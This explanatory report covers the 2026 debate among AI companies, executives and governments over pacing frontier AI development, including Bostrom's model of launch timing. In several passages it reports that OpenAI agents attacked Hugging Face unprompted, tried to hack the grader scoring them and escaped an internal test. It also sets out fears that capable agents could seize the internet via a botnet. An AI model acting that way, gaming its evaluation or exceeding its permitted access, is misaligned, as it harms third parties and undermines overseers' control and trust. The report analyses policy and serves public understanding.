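# Why actors who want powerful AI disagree about how fast to build it

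## Who wants powerful AI, and what do they disagree about?

Powerful AI is AI that matches or exceeds top human experts across most intellectual work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States are trying to build it, as are Alibaba and others in China. Their investors, suppliers and governments mostly want them to succeed. But these groups disagree about how fast to build it, who should build it and who should check the work, and in 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began to argue about this in public. Much of the argument is among people who want advanced AI built, though some people want it banned.

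### Terms

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that it was likely to arrive within a year or two if extra computing power kept improving models as it had for a decade. Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than human experts.

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable models of their time. California's transparency law sets the threshold by computing power, defining a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (*California SB 53*, 2025, archived by AGORA). OpenAI is a frontier developer, but a hospital software firm that builds a product on OpenAI's model is not.

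Capabilities are what a model is able to do, and alignment is the match between its aims and behaviour and what its developers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), draws a similar distinction. Capabilities have been growing. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could finish software jobs that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could finish jobs that take twelve hours. An incident at OpenAI that became public in July 2026 shows that capable models can still be misaligned. A swarm of the company's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked targets without being asked to, including the AI company Hugging Face. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

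A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable models. OpenAI made a small one after that incident, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said had forced the company to halt model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Pacing means that developers deliberately slow the growth of capabilities while development continues, for instance by holding a new model back until outside evaluators have confirmed its safeguards. Much of the worry about speed comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of the research. AI systems do not yet carry out this whole cycle themselves, but they already do parts of it. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, while people still chose which problems to work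 on.

Diffusion is the spread of AI to users, firms and countries, and also the spread of the ability to build or modify it. It is very uneven. At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that over half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Developers can speed up diffusion by releasing open weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does. This means publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and change it. Developers cannot take the weights back once people have downloaded them.

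### What the builders hope for

Both camps have high hopes for powerful AI. Amodei, who wants to slow down, believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years and greatly raise economic growth. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a July 2026 statement asking for the means to slow AI development. The statement opens with the prospect of "a dramatically better future" (reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Even the people who signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called for a halt to the largest training runs, looked forward to "a flourishing future with AI".

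Beyond these common hopes, each kind of actor has something of its own to gain. Frontier developers are partly after money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors of a possible $30 trillion market while its chief executive, Amodei, was calling for restraint. In January 2026 Amodei wrote of "literally trillions of dollars per year" and described a prize that large as a trap, because it makes restraint hard for a whole civilisation, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Developers also gain influence over how the technology turns out. Anthropic's founders wanted to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, which would be hard to do if it lagged behind its competitors.

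Chip makers make money whichever developer wins the race. Nvidia sells the processors on which most developers train and run their models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has criticised the push for a slowdown. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press survey of the industry, quotes him as saying "we don't need any new laws". Investors have committed much of their money in advance. Developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres by early 2026, and each year of delay pushes back the return.

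The leading governments, especially those of the United States and China, want growth and security. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who think the first state to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, which would make coming second worth very little. They expect that once AI automates AI research, a small lead in capabilities will grow until rivals can no longer close it. On this view, the leader will then use its advantage to develop weapons, perhaps cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate or missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence.

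States without a frontier developer have different interests. A country in India's position gains mainly from using and adapting AI, so the terms on which it can get models probably matter more to it than how soon the next one arrives. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety to "fair access to compute and data" and to responsible openness of models.

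### Five questions inside "fast or slow"

Actors who want powerful AI disagree about at least five questions, and an actor's answer to one does not determine its answers to the others. News coverage tends to sort them into those who want to speed up and those who want to slow down, which leaves out much of this disagreement.

1. *When to build.* Huang thinks each company should pace itself until it is confident of releasing something the market would appreciate. The employees who signed the July statement want tools that could slow the whole frontier at once.
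2. *How safe is safe enough.* The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In his June 2026 proposal Amodei would let the government block a model if outside testing turned up unacceptable risks in cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research, which leaves more room for doubt.
3. *How widely to share.* Vaishnaw wants openness. Anthropic wants a crackdown on large-scale "distillation", the training of one model on another's outputs, but Willison also quotes the assurance that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".
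4. *How much to delegate,* meaning how much work and how many decisions to hand over to AI systems. Anthropic's engineers have handed over most of their coding. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, says that AI outside human control is not worth pursuing, a principle that does not yet tell an engineer which decisions to keep.
5. *Who decides.* Elon Musk doubts that officials can judge a frontier model and would give competitors a week or two to examine it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body, probably with industry funding. Nadella objects to control by "a handful of entities", as Huamani reports.

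Amodei wants strict regulation of frontier models but faster approval of the medicines that AI may help to discover, so his position doesn't fit on a single scale from slow to fast. For the models, he wants something like the rules for aircraft, with compulsory third-party tests and a government able to keep a dangerous model off the market. A drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the approval pipeline, and he wants agencies to prepare now to accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal studies, and simulated control groups in place of some trial patients. The two positions are consistent, because he fears that regulation will miss the risks of the models and delay the benefits of the drugs.

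### Facts, values and positions

Two actors can give opposite answers to the same question for different reasons, and each reason requires a different remedy.

Actors often disagree about how fast to build powerful AI because they believe different things about the world, so even people with the same values could favor different policies. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines: "dominance", "extinction" and "replacement". Holders of the first two largely agree about how quickly superintelligence will come and how powerful it will be, but disagree about whether its builders will be able to control it. Someone who thinks they will has a reason to build it first, while someone who thinks they won't has a reason to keep everyone from building it. Holders of the "replacement" doctrine expect slower progress and an AI that takes over many human tasks without overturning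 the military or economic order, so both racing and stopping seem less urgent to them.

Evidence can resolve this kind of disagreement, and it does sometimes change people's minds. Amodei thinks the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023, but he changed his mind about slowing down in 2026, citing faster progress through AI-built AI and the OpenAI incident. However, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" about when to act: policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

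Other disagreements would remain even with perfect information. Suppose two people agree on how much a year's delay would lower the risk of catastrophe and how many patients would die waiting for cures. They may still choose differently, because one gives more weight to people who are ill now and the other to everyone who might live later. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards, cares about both groups. No experiment can settle which of the two people is right, so they need a way of deciding together that both can accept, such as a vote or a bargain that compensates those harmed by the choice.

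Other actors agree on the facts and the values but still cannot do what they both prefer. If two developers each think the pace is dangerous but expect the other to carry on regardless, both may carry on. Axios likens the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain if both cooperated. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder", he wrote in a comment that thezvi quotes. More evidence of danger would do little to change what developers do if they already believe in the danger. An agreement might, if it also bound their rivals and each could check that the others were keeping it. Anthropic set a similar condition when it spoke of a pause in June 2026. According to Fortune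 (2026), several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, denies that developers are stuck in this way. He argues that legal liability already gives every company a reason to train its models safely, and that each can set its own pace. So the actors also disagree about a factual question, namely how much competition limits their choices.

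These reasons are hard to tell apart from outside. Karpf notes that the company calling for a slower race was also winning it, and Huang's faith in market forces suits his business of selling chips. Neither observation shows that the company or Huang is wrong or insincere. A fairer test is whether a new finding or a rival's promise to stop would change an actor's mind.

### From "pause" to "pacing"

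In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published its open letter calling on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check them. Other AI development could continue. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the companies to stop and that a "race to the bottom" had locked them in. Amodei, whose own company would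 have been bound by the pause, objects that nobody could have used the time well, because studying the models of 2023 to learn about alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Between 2023 and 2026, the language of proposals to slow frontier AI shifted from "pause" to "pace". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Anthropic in June 2026 as still wanting the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, which critics at the Internet Governance Project (2026) treated as a revival of the 2023 pause. By late July the employees' statement referred instead to tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". thezvi thinks this wording helped to win signatures, since people could support preparing a way to slow development without agreeing that it was time to use it. In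 September Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting model training, and Altman said that progress would stay rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be". Pacing is a weaker demand than a pause, and it is also harder to check. An inspector with enough access could establish whether a company had trained anything more powerful than GPT-4 in the past six months, but would need an agreed measure of speed to judge whether it was building at what Amodei calls "a balanced rate".

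## What did AI companies ask for in 2026, and where did they part?

In July 2026 employees of the largest AI companies asked for a way to slow AI development in case they ever needed one. By September several chief executives wanted to start slowing it. Most of them used the word "pacing", but they had different plans in mind. Zuckerberg and Huang rejected a coordinated slowdown outright.

### The July statement

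On 28 July staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few smaller companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked only that the US government back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. They did not list the tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts think the developers want neutral guidance backed by governments, a way to verify that a slowdown is happening, and the same rules for every company at the same time.

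By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed the statement, 267 of them anonymously, according to the copy of the list that akrolsmir saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week later, Josh Gottheimer's office put the number above 1,300 in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

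Support varied widely between companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. He found Musk's xAI conspicuously missing. The signatures show that many senior researchers were worried, but not what most employees thought.

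The signatories asked for the ability to slow down because they expected to need it at short notice, if at all. They believed that developers might be close to automating AI research, that nobody could predict how much this would speed up AI development, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. If they are right, the tools for a slowdown have to exist before anyone knows whether to use them. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that failing to plan for one "would be negligent".

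The Decoder pointed out at the time that this request also suited people who disagreed about almost everything else. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed but promised to fight any permanent pause. OpenAI's endorsement said only that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". So the number of signatures is poor evidence of support for slowing down in 2026.

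Critics objected at once. In The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American developers slowed down, and the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky said the companies "could just stop". Others suspected the leading developers of trying to keep competitors out. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, thought instead that the signatories had played down the danger, and that engineers with similar doubts about a bridge would close it immediately.

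Sinofsky's objection is partly fair, since any of these companies could have slowed its own work without asking Washington. But the signatories wanted to slow frontier AI development as a whole, and no company could do that by stopping alone.

### Amodei's September essay

OpenAI was already calling for a slower race when Amodei published his plan. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported the company's appeal on 9 September in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Around the same time, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, promised to support international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". Two days later, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rivals.

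Anthropic was under pressure from its own staff. That week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on model training at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's safety leads, agreeing with Coxon and putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

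In July Amodei had asked for the option to slow down, and in his essay of 12 September he wanted to use it. He wrote that since roughly the summer AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His other reason was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but Amodei thought that an equally misaligned group of more capable agents could have been catastrophic. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

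He would worry less about fast progress if alignment were keeping up, and less about the incident if the next models were years away. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment work before models reached critical levels of capability. The forecast of six to twelve months is his own judgement, and someone who expects slower progress or better safeguards could accept his account of the incident and still reject his conclusion.

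His plan has three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer gives outside inspectors lasting, employee-like access. They have offices, badges and company laptops, and they check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments. They also report incidents and help to assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process. Amodei took the idea partly from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Nolan reports that its evaluators may publish their findings without the company's editorial control.
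2. *Coordination among democracies.* Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". They would need help from governments, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the possible agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then tests before models are released, then a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

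### The leaders who agreed with him

Altman agreed, and he acknowledged the cost. Developers who take safety seriously have to monitor their models and write safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. This work takes money and time, so a company that does it properly will build more slowly than it could. "Pacing will be well worth this cost," Altman wrote. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he thought pacing would help people stay confident that American companies were building AI responsibly. He also promised to follow Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators, and said OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

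Altman fears both that people will lose control of powerful systems and that a few people or companies will gain control of them, Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A slowdown could reduce the first risk but increase the second. Critics quoted in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) expect a slowdown among the largest companies to consolidate their power just as others are trying to catch up. The effect would depend on the terms, because a limit on only the most capable models would let smaller companies close the gap, whereas requiring expensive tests for everyone would hold them back.

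Hassabis called Amodei's direction "correct for meeting this critical moment" but thought the details needed work. In July, he had already proposed a standards body that would review frontier models before launch and test them for risks to national security. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, says other AI leaders endorsed the proposal. Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees the American brokerage firms that fund it. He argues that only industry funding is likely to pay for the experts and computing power that large-scale testing needs. He is probably right, but the testers would then depend for income on the companies they test.

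Musk reposted the essay and wrote "Dario is right", but his own proposal is for competitors to review each new model. Each company gains by finding faults in a rival's model, so he expects them to "keep the others honest". The same incentive could lead them to exaggerate faults to delay a rival. Amodei would have independent evaluators review models and let a government agency block them. Musk's endorsement therefore doesn't settle who should have the power to block a model.

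Microsoft's Nadella welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but he did not want the frontier developers to run the effort by themselves. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, also wants to develop advanced AI safely, but he objects to the kind of AI that Anthropic is building. He thinks Anthropic treats Claude too much like a person, and that this makes an already immense problem of control harder. If he is right, Anthropic could still be building the wrong kind of AI even if it slowed down.

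### The leaders who did not

Zuckerberg's case rests on legal liability. In its strongest form, the argument is that a company that must pay for the harm it causes will take care without any agreement with its rivals, and that a common speed limit would hold back careful companies along with careless ones. He also objects to the alternative on principle. On the day his chief scientist signed the July statement, Zuckerberg described rival developers' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values".

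Liability gives companies a limited reason to be careful. Courts usually award damages after the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it is worth, so it would lose far less in the worst disasters than everyone else would. Amodei therefore wants regulation as well as liability, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Huang would also let each company set its own pace, but his argument is about engineering. He made it in San Francisco on 15 September at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, where Amodei and Altman spoke the same day.

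### Three speeches at Dreamforce

Amodei compared the situation to a brake failure in a competitor's car. He said a responsible carmaker would check its own brakes, spend more on safety and help write an industry-wide standard rather than mock the competitor. He did not mention OpenAI, but the comparison clearly fits the Hugging Face incident.

Amodei also tried to reassure the businesses in the audience. Huxiu's *刚刚，OpenAI与Anthropic CEO罕见同台，黄仁勋当场唱反调* (2026), a Chinese account of the event, reports that he estimated companies were getting only 5% to 10% of the value that existing models could give them. One Anthropic executive, for example, now asks Claude for the ten deals most likely to fall through and a plan to save them, instead of reading through sales dashboards. Few organisations work like this yet, so Amodei expects businesses to keep gaining from AI for a long time even if models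 stop improving. If his estimate is right, most businesses would lose little from pacing, but a patient might still lose a great deal if the cure for their disease depends on a model that nobody has built yet.

Altman was less friendly on stage than he had been online. He said he was disappointed that companies suggested they would slow down only if their rivals did, and asked whether a company that talks like that would drop its own standards as soon as a competitor behaved badly. Huxiu reads this as an attack on Amodei. The criticism fits only part of Amodei's plan. The second and third steps need other companies and countries to join, but Anthropic had agreed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone.

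Altman wanted cooperation too. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) notes that Altman had called for a compact between Washington and Beijing and said OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google. His two positions are compatible if each company owes a minimum of safety whatever its rivals do, and slowing down further makes sense only if they all take part, but he would then have to say where that minimum ends.

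*AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*, by the South Korean reporter 정 (2026), says that Huang, who spoke last, agreed that safety comes first but called it an engineering problem that companies can solve without giving up speed. He said engineers should build good test environments and push their systems to the limit in them. If they still don't trust a system, he said, "Don't release it". His advice to a company with an unsafe product was to "pace yourself", and to the industry as a whole, to "run as fast as you can". He thinks the market and existing product liability law punish defects well enough, and he asked why one company's failure should stop everyone else. President Trump, who also opposes a slowdown, had phoned in to a conference the day before to support Huang.

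Huang is right that much of safety is engineering, and that faster progress has often come with better safety equipment, as it did in cars. But his advice about release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test, and one of the two models involved was a research system the company never meant to release. Huang could reply that a test environment that agents can escape is also an engineering fault. The dispute is then about whether engineers can find such faults before they do serious damage, and whether the damage from one company's mistake stays small enough for that company to repair.

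### Where "pacing" means different things

The table sets out what each leader had proposed by early December 2026.

| Actor | What to slow | Who should slow it | Reason | Commercial position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Growth in capabilities, especially when AI builds AI | Companies, then democracies, then a wider group including China | Safety work needs time to catch up | Frontier developer that sold shares to the public in November |
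| Altman (OpenAI) | Progress, by as much as safety work requires | Each company, and also shared rules | Loss of control and concentrated power | Frontier developer that put off selling shares to the public |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Release, until a model passes tests | A standards body with industry funding | Risks to national security | Frontier developer inside a large, profitable company |
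| Musk (xAI) | Release, for a week or two of review | Competitors | They know the technology and want to find faults | Would see its rivals' models early |
| Nadella (Microsoft) | Development, where alignment needs time | A broad group of countries, companies and academics | AI must stay under human control | Sells AI products and cloud computing |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | Only a company's own unsafe training | That company | Liability already encourages care | Frontier developer with a large advertising business |
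| Huang (Nvidia) | Only products that are not ready | The company that makes them | Safety is an engineering problem | Sells chips to most developers |

*Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that the last column explains much of the disagreement. That explanation fits Huang well enough, but it fits developers less well. Anthropic and Meta both compete at the frontier, yet their chief executives disagree, and Zuckerberg also disagrees with his own chief scientist.

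The leaders who agree on slowing down differ most over what should set the pace. For Altman, the slowdown is a side effect of safety work. If a company learned to monitor its models and write its safety cases twice as fast, it could speed up again. Amodei also wants developers to take the time that safety work needs, but he would add a limit on the rate of progress, so a company that finished its checks early might still have to wait. The two plans would have similar effects while safety work is slow, but Altman's would allow faster development if AI systems began to do most of that work.

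Embedded evaluators had the widest support, perhaps because they don't make anyone slow down. They can tell the public whether a company has kept its promises, but they have no speed limit to check if the company never promised one. OpenAI and Microsoft could therefore support Amodei's first step without accepting his second.

### What the companies had done by early December

Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators. He also discloses that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He writes that no incident had prompted the decision, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining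 Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a second measure. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable.

These steps came while Anthropic was speeding up. A few weeks earlier, METR, a nonprofit Anthropic had invited to study its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion in the largest public share sale on record. A six-week delay is short given that speedup, but Amodei calls it substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more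 than a few months apart.

OpenAI had said in September that it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while its safety work continued. On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, it published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". Slowing down would only postpone that problem, so they want to limit how capable AI becomes as well as how quickly it gets there.

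The company also said it had temporarily stopped training and testing its top models to work on safety and security, as ai-today.org reports in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). To help developers agree on a measure of progress, the company published how its models' perplexity had changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Anthropic shared comparable figures on 4 December, according to Mowshowitz's *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026).

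Google DeepMind had been in private talks with OpenAI and Anthropic since at least September. Huxiu reports that the three companies had discussed setting up a permanent industry safety body. Meta and Nvidia had made no such commitment in September, when Zuckerberg and Huang argued that each company should set its own pace. OpenAI and Anthropic were now exchanging data but had not agreed on a limit. Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reports that they still disagreed about how to measure the speed of progress and when to slow down.

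## How much risk is worth taking to get the benefits sooner?

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on how to measure AI progress, they would still have to decide how much risk to accept to get cures and economic growth sooner. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a serious subject, has tried to calculate an answer.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) likens humanity to a heart surgery patient who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually if nothing changes. Critics of the AI race often compare it to Russian roulette instead.

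He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later. Much of the disagreement about his results comes from the choice between these views.

### Launching now or never

Suppose people can expect to live A more years without superintelligence and B more years if its launch succeeds, and that a failed launch kills everyone at once. If the chance of failure is x, launching immediately gives people (1 − x)·B more years on average. That is more than the A years they would get without a launch whenever x is below 1 − A/B.

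Bostrom sets A at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the age of the median person (a little over 30). For B, he imagines medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of those 20-year-olds die each year, and at that rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average. The cut-off is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Someone who cared only about their expected years of life should prefer an immediate launch to no launch, even if the launch had a 95% chance of killing them.

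The cut-off depends heavily on B. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would drop to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good. Bostrom also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in ten got it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years and the cut-off would still be 77%. But the other nine would be risking their lives without getting any benefit.

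In any case, most people who want to pace AI still want it built, so the more useful question is how long to wait.

### Waiting for better safety

Bostrom's timing model assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before launch, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years, and that the chance falls to one in 1,400 after a successful launch. It also assumes that safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting therefore makes the launch safer, but some people die who would have lived to benefit from it. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would save no more expected life than would be lost to another year of deaths.

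The best wait is eight months if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour launching early. When a 20% risk falls by 90% a year, most of it is gone after 1.3 years. When it falls by only 1% a year, waiting reduces it so little that people do better to launch immediately.

Bostrom's 2.5% annual death rate probably overstates the harm of short delays. People mostly die when they are old, so far fewer than 2.5% of those now alive will die in the next year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than 1% of the world's 8 billion people. Replacing 2.5% with 1% in his formula lengthens the eight-month wait to more than eight years. The true rate would rise as today's population aged, so the error matters most for delays of a few years, which is the range Amodei and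 Altman are arguing about.

### What a year of life is worth

Bostrom calculates that launching now is better than never launching if the risk is below 97%, but this assumes that people value a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people care less about things the further off they are, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and 40 years shrink to about 18. The cut-off then falls from 97% to 44%.

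On the other hand, life after superintelligence might be better as well as longer, which makes people more eager to reach it. Bostrom also considers diminishing returns: ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. The table shows how the best length of time to wait changes as he adds each of these in turn.

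| What Bostrom counts | 20% risk, falling 50% a year | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 2.6 years | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| Also a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Also life twice as good after launch | 1.9 years | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
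| Also diminishing returns | 2.3 years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

When safety improves quickly, these choices about value hardly matter, and everyone should wait about two years. When safety improves by only 1% a year, they can change the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. Two people with different attitudes to the future could therefore agree on a date if they expected safety research to go well, but disagree by decades if they expected it to go badly.

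Even a much better future would not justify launching regardless of the risk. If life after launch were a thousand times better, losing it in a failed launch would also be a thousand times worse. With the 3% discount rate and a risk that halves each year, people facing a risk above about 7% should wait, however good life after launch would be. But the risk at the best launch date can still be large. With everything in the table included, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year is still about 21% by then.

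Some ethical theories give extra weight to helping the worst off, and Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if it goes wrong, and many of them would not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch. Poor people also have fewer years left on average than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations. This argument works only if the poor would get the new medicine, and they might receive the benefits last while bearing the same risk as everyone else.

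Bostrom rejects the view that the young deserve extra weight because a person who reaches seventy has already had a full life, a view that would favour a longer wait. He thinks people undervalue extra years in old age only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would have given up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

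### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after developers first had a system capable enough to launch, because researchers could then study that system and use it in their work. He supposes the risk would fall at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and then 2%.

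Suppose powerful AI is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety improves by 5% a year in the meantime. The best plan is to pause for about nine months between building the system and launching it. If developers could also choose how soon to build it, the best plan would be to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years, launching about four and a half years earlier. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should hurry to build powerful AI but be prepared to take time before deploying it.

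A pause of 1.3 years recurs in his results because that is when his assumed period of fast progress in safety research ends. If that period lasted three years, or never came, the best pause would be different. The slogan's value therefore depends on his guess about when safety research is most productive.

It also assumes that a system is safe until it is launched. In Bostrom's calculations the catastrophe can happen only at launch, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. If a much more capable system could escape from a developer's computers in the same way, hurrying to build it would bring the danger forward too. Bostrom does consider the possibility that the world becomes more dangerous during the pause, for example because similar AI helps people make biological weapons, and finds that the pause should then be shorter. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment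 work, which is about as long as many of Bostrom's pauses, but because unlaunched systems can be dangerous, he wants that time before models reach critical levels of capability.

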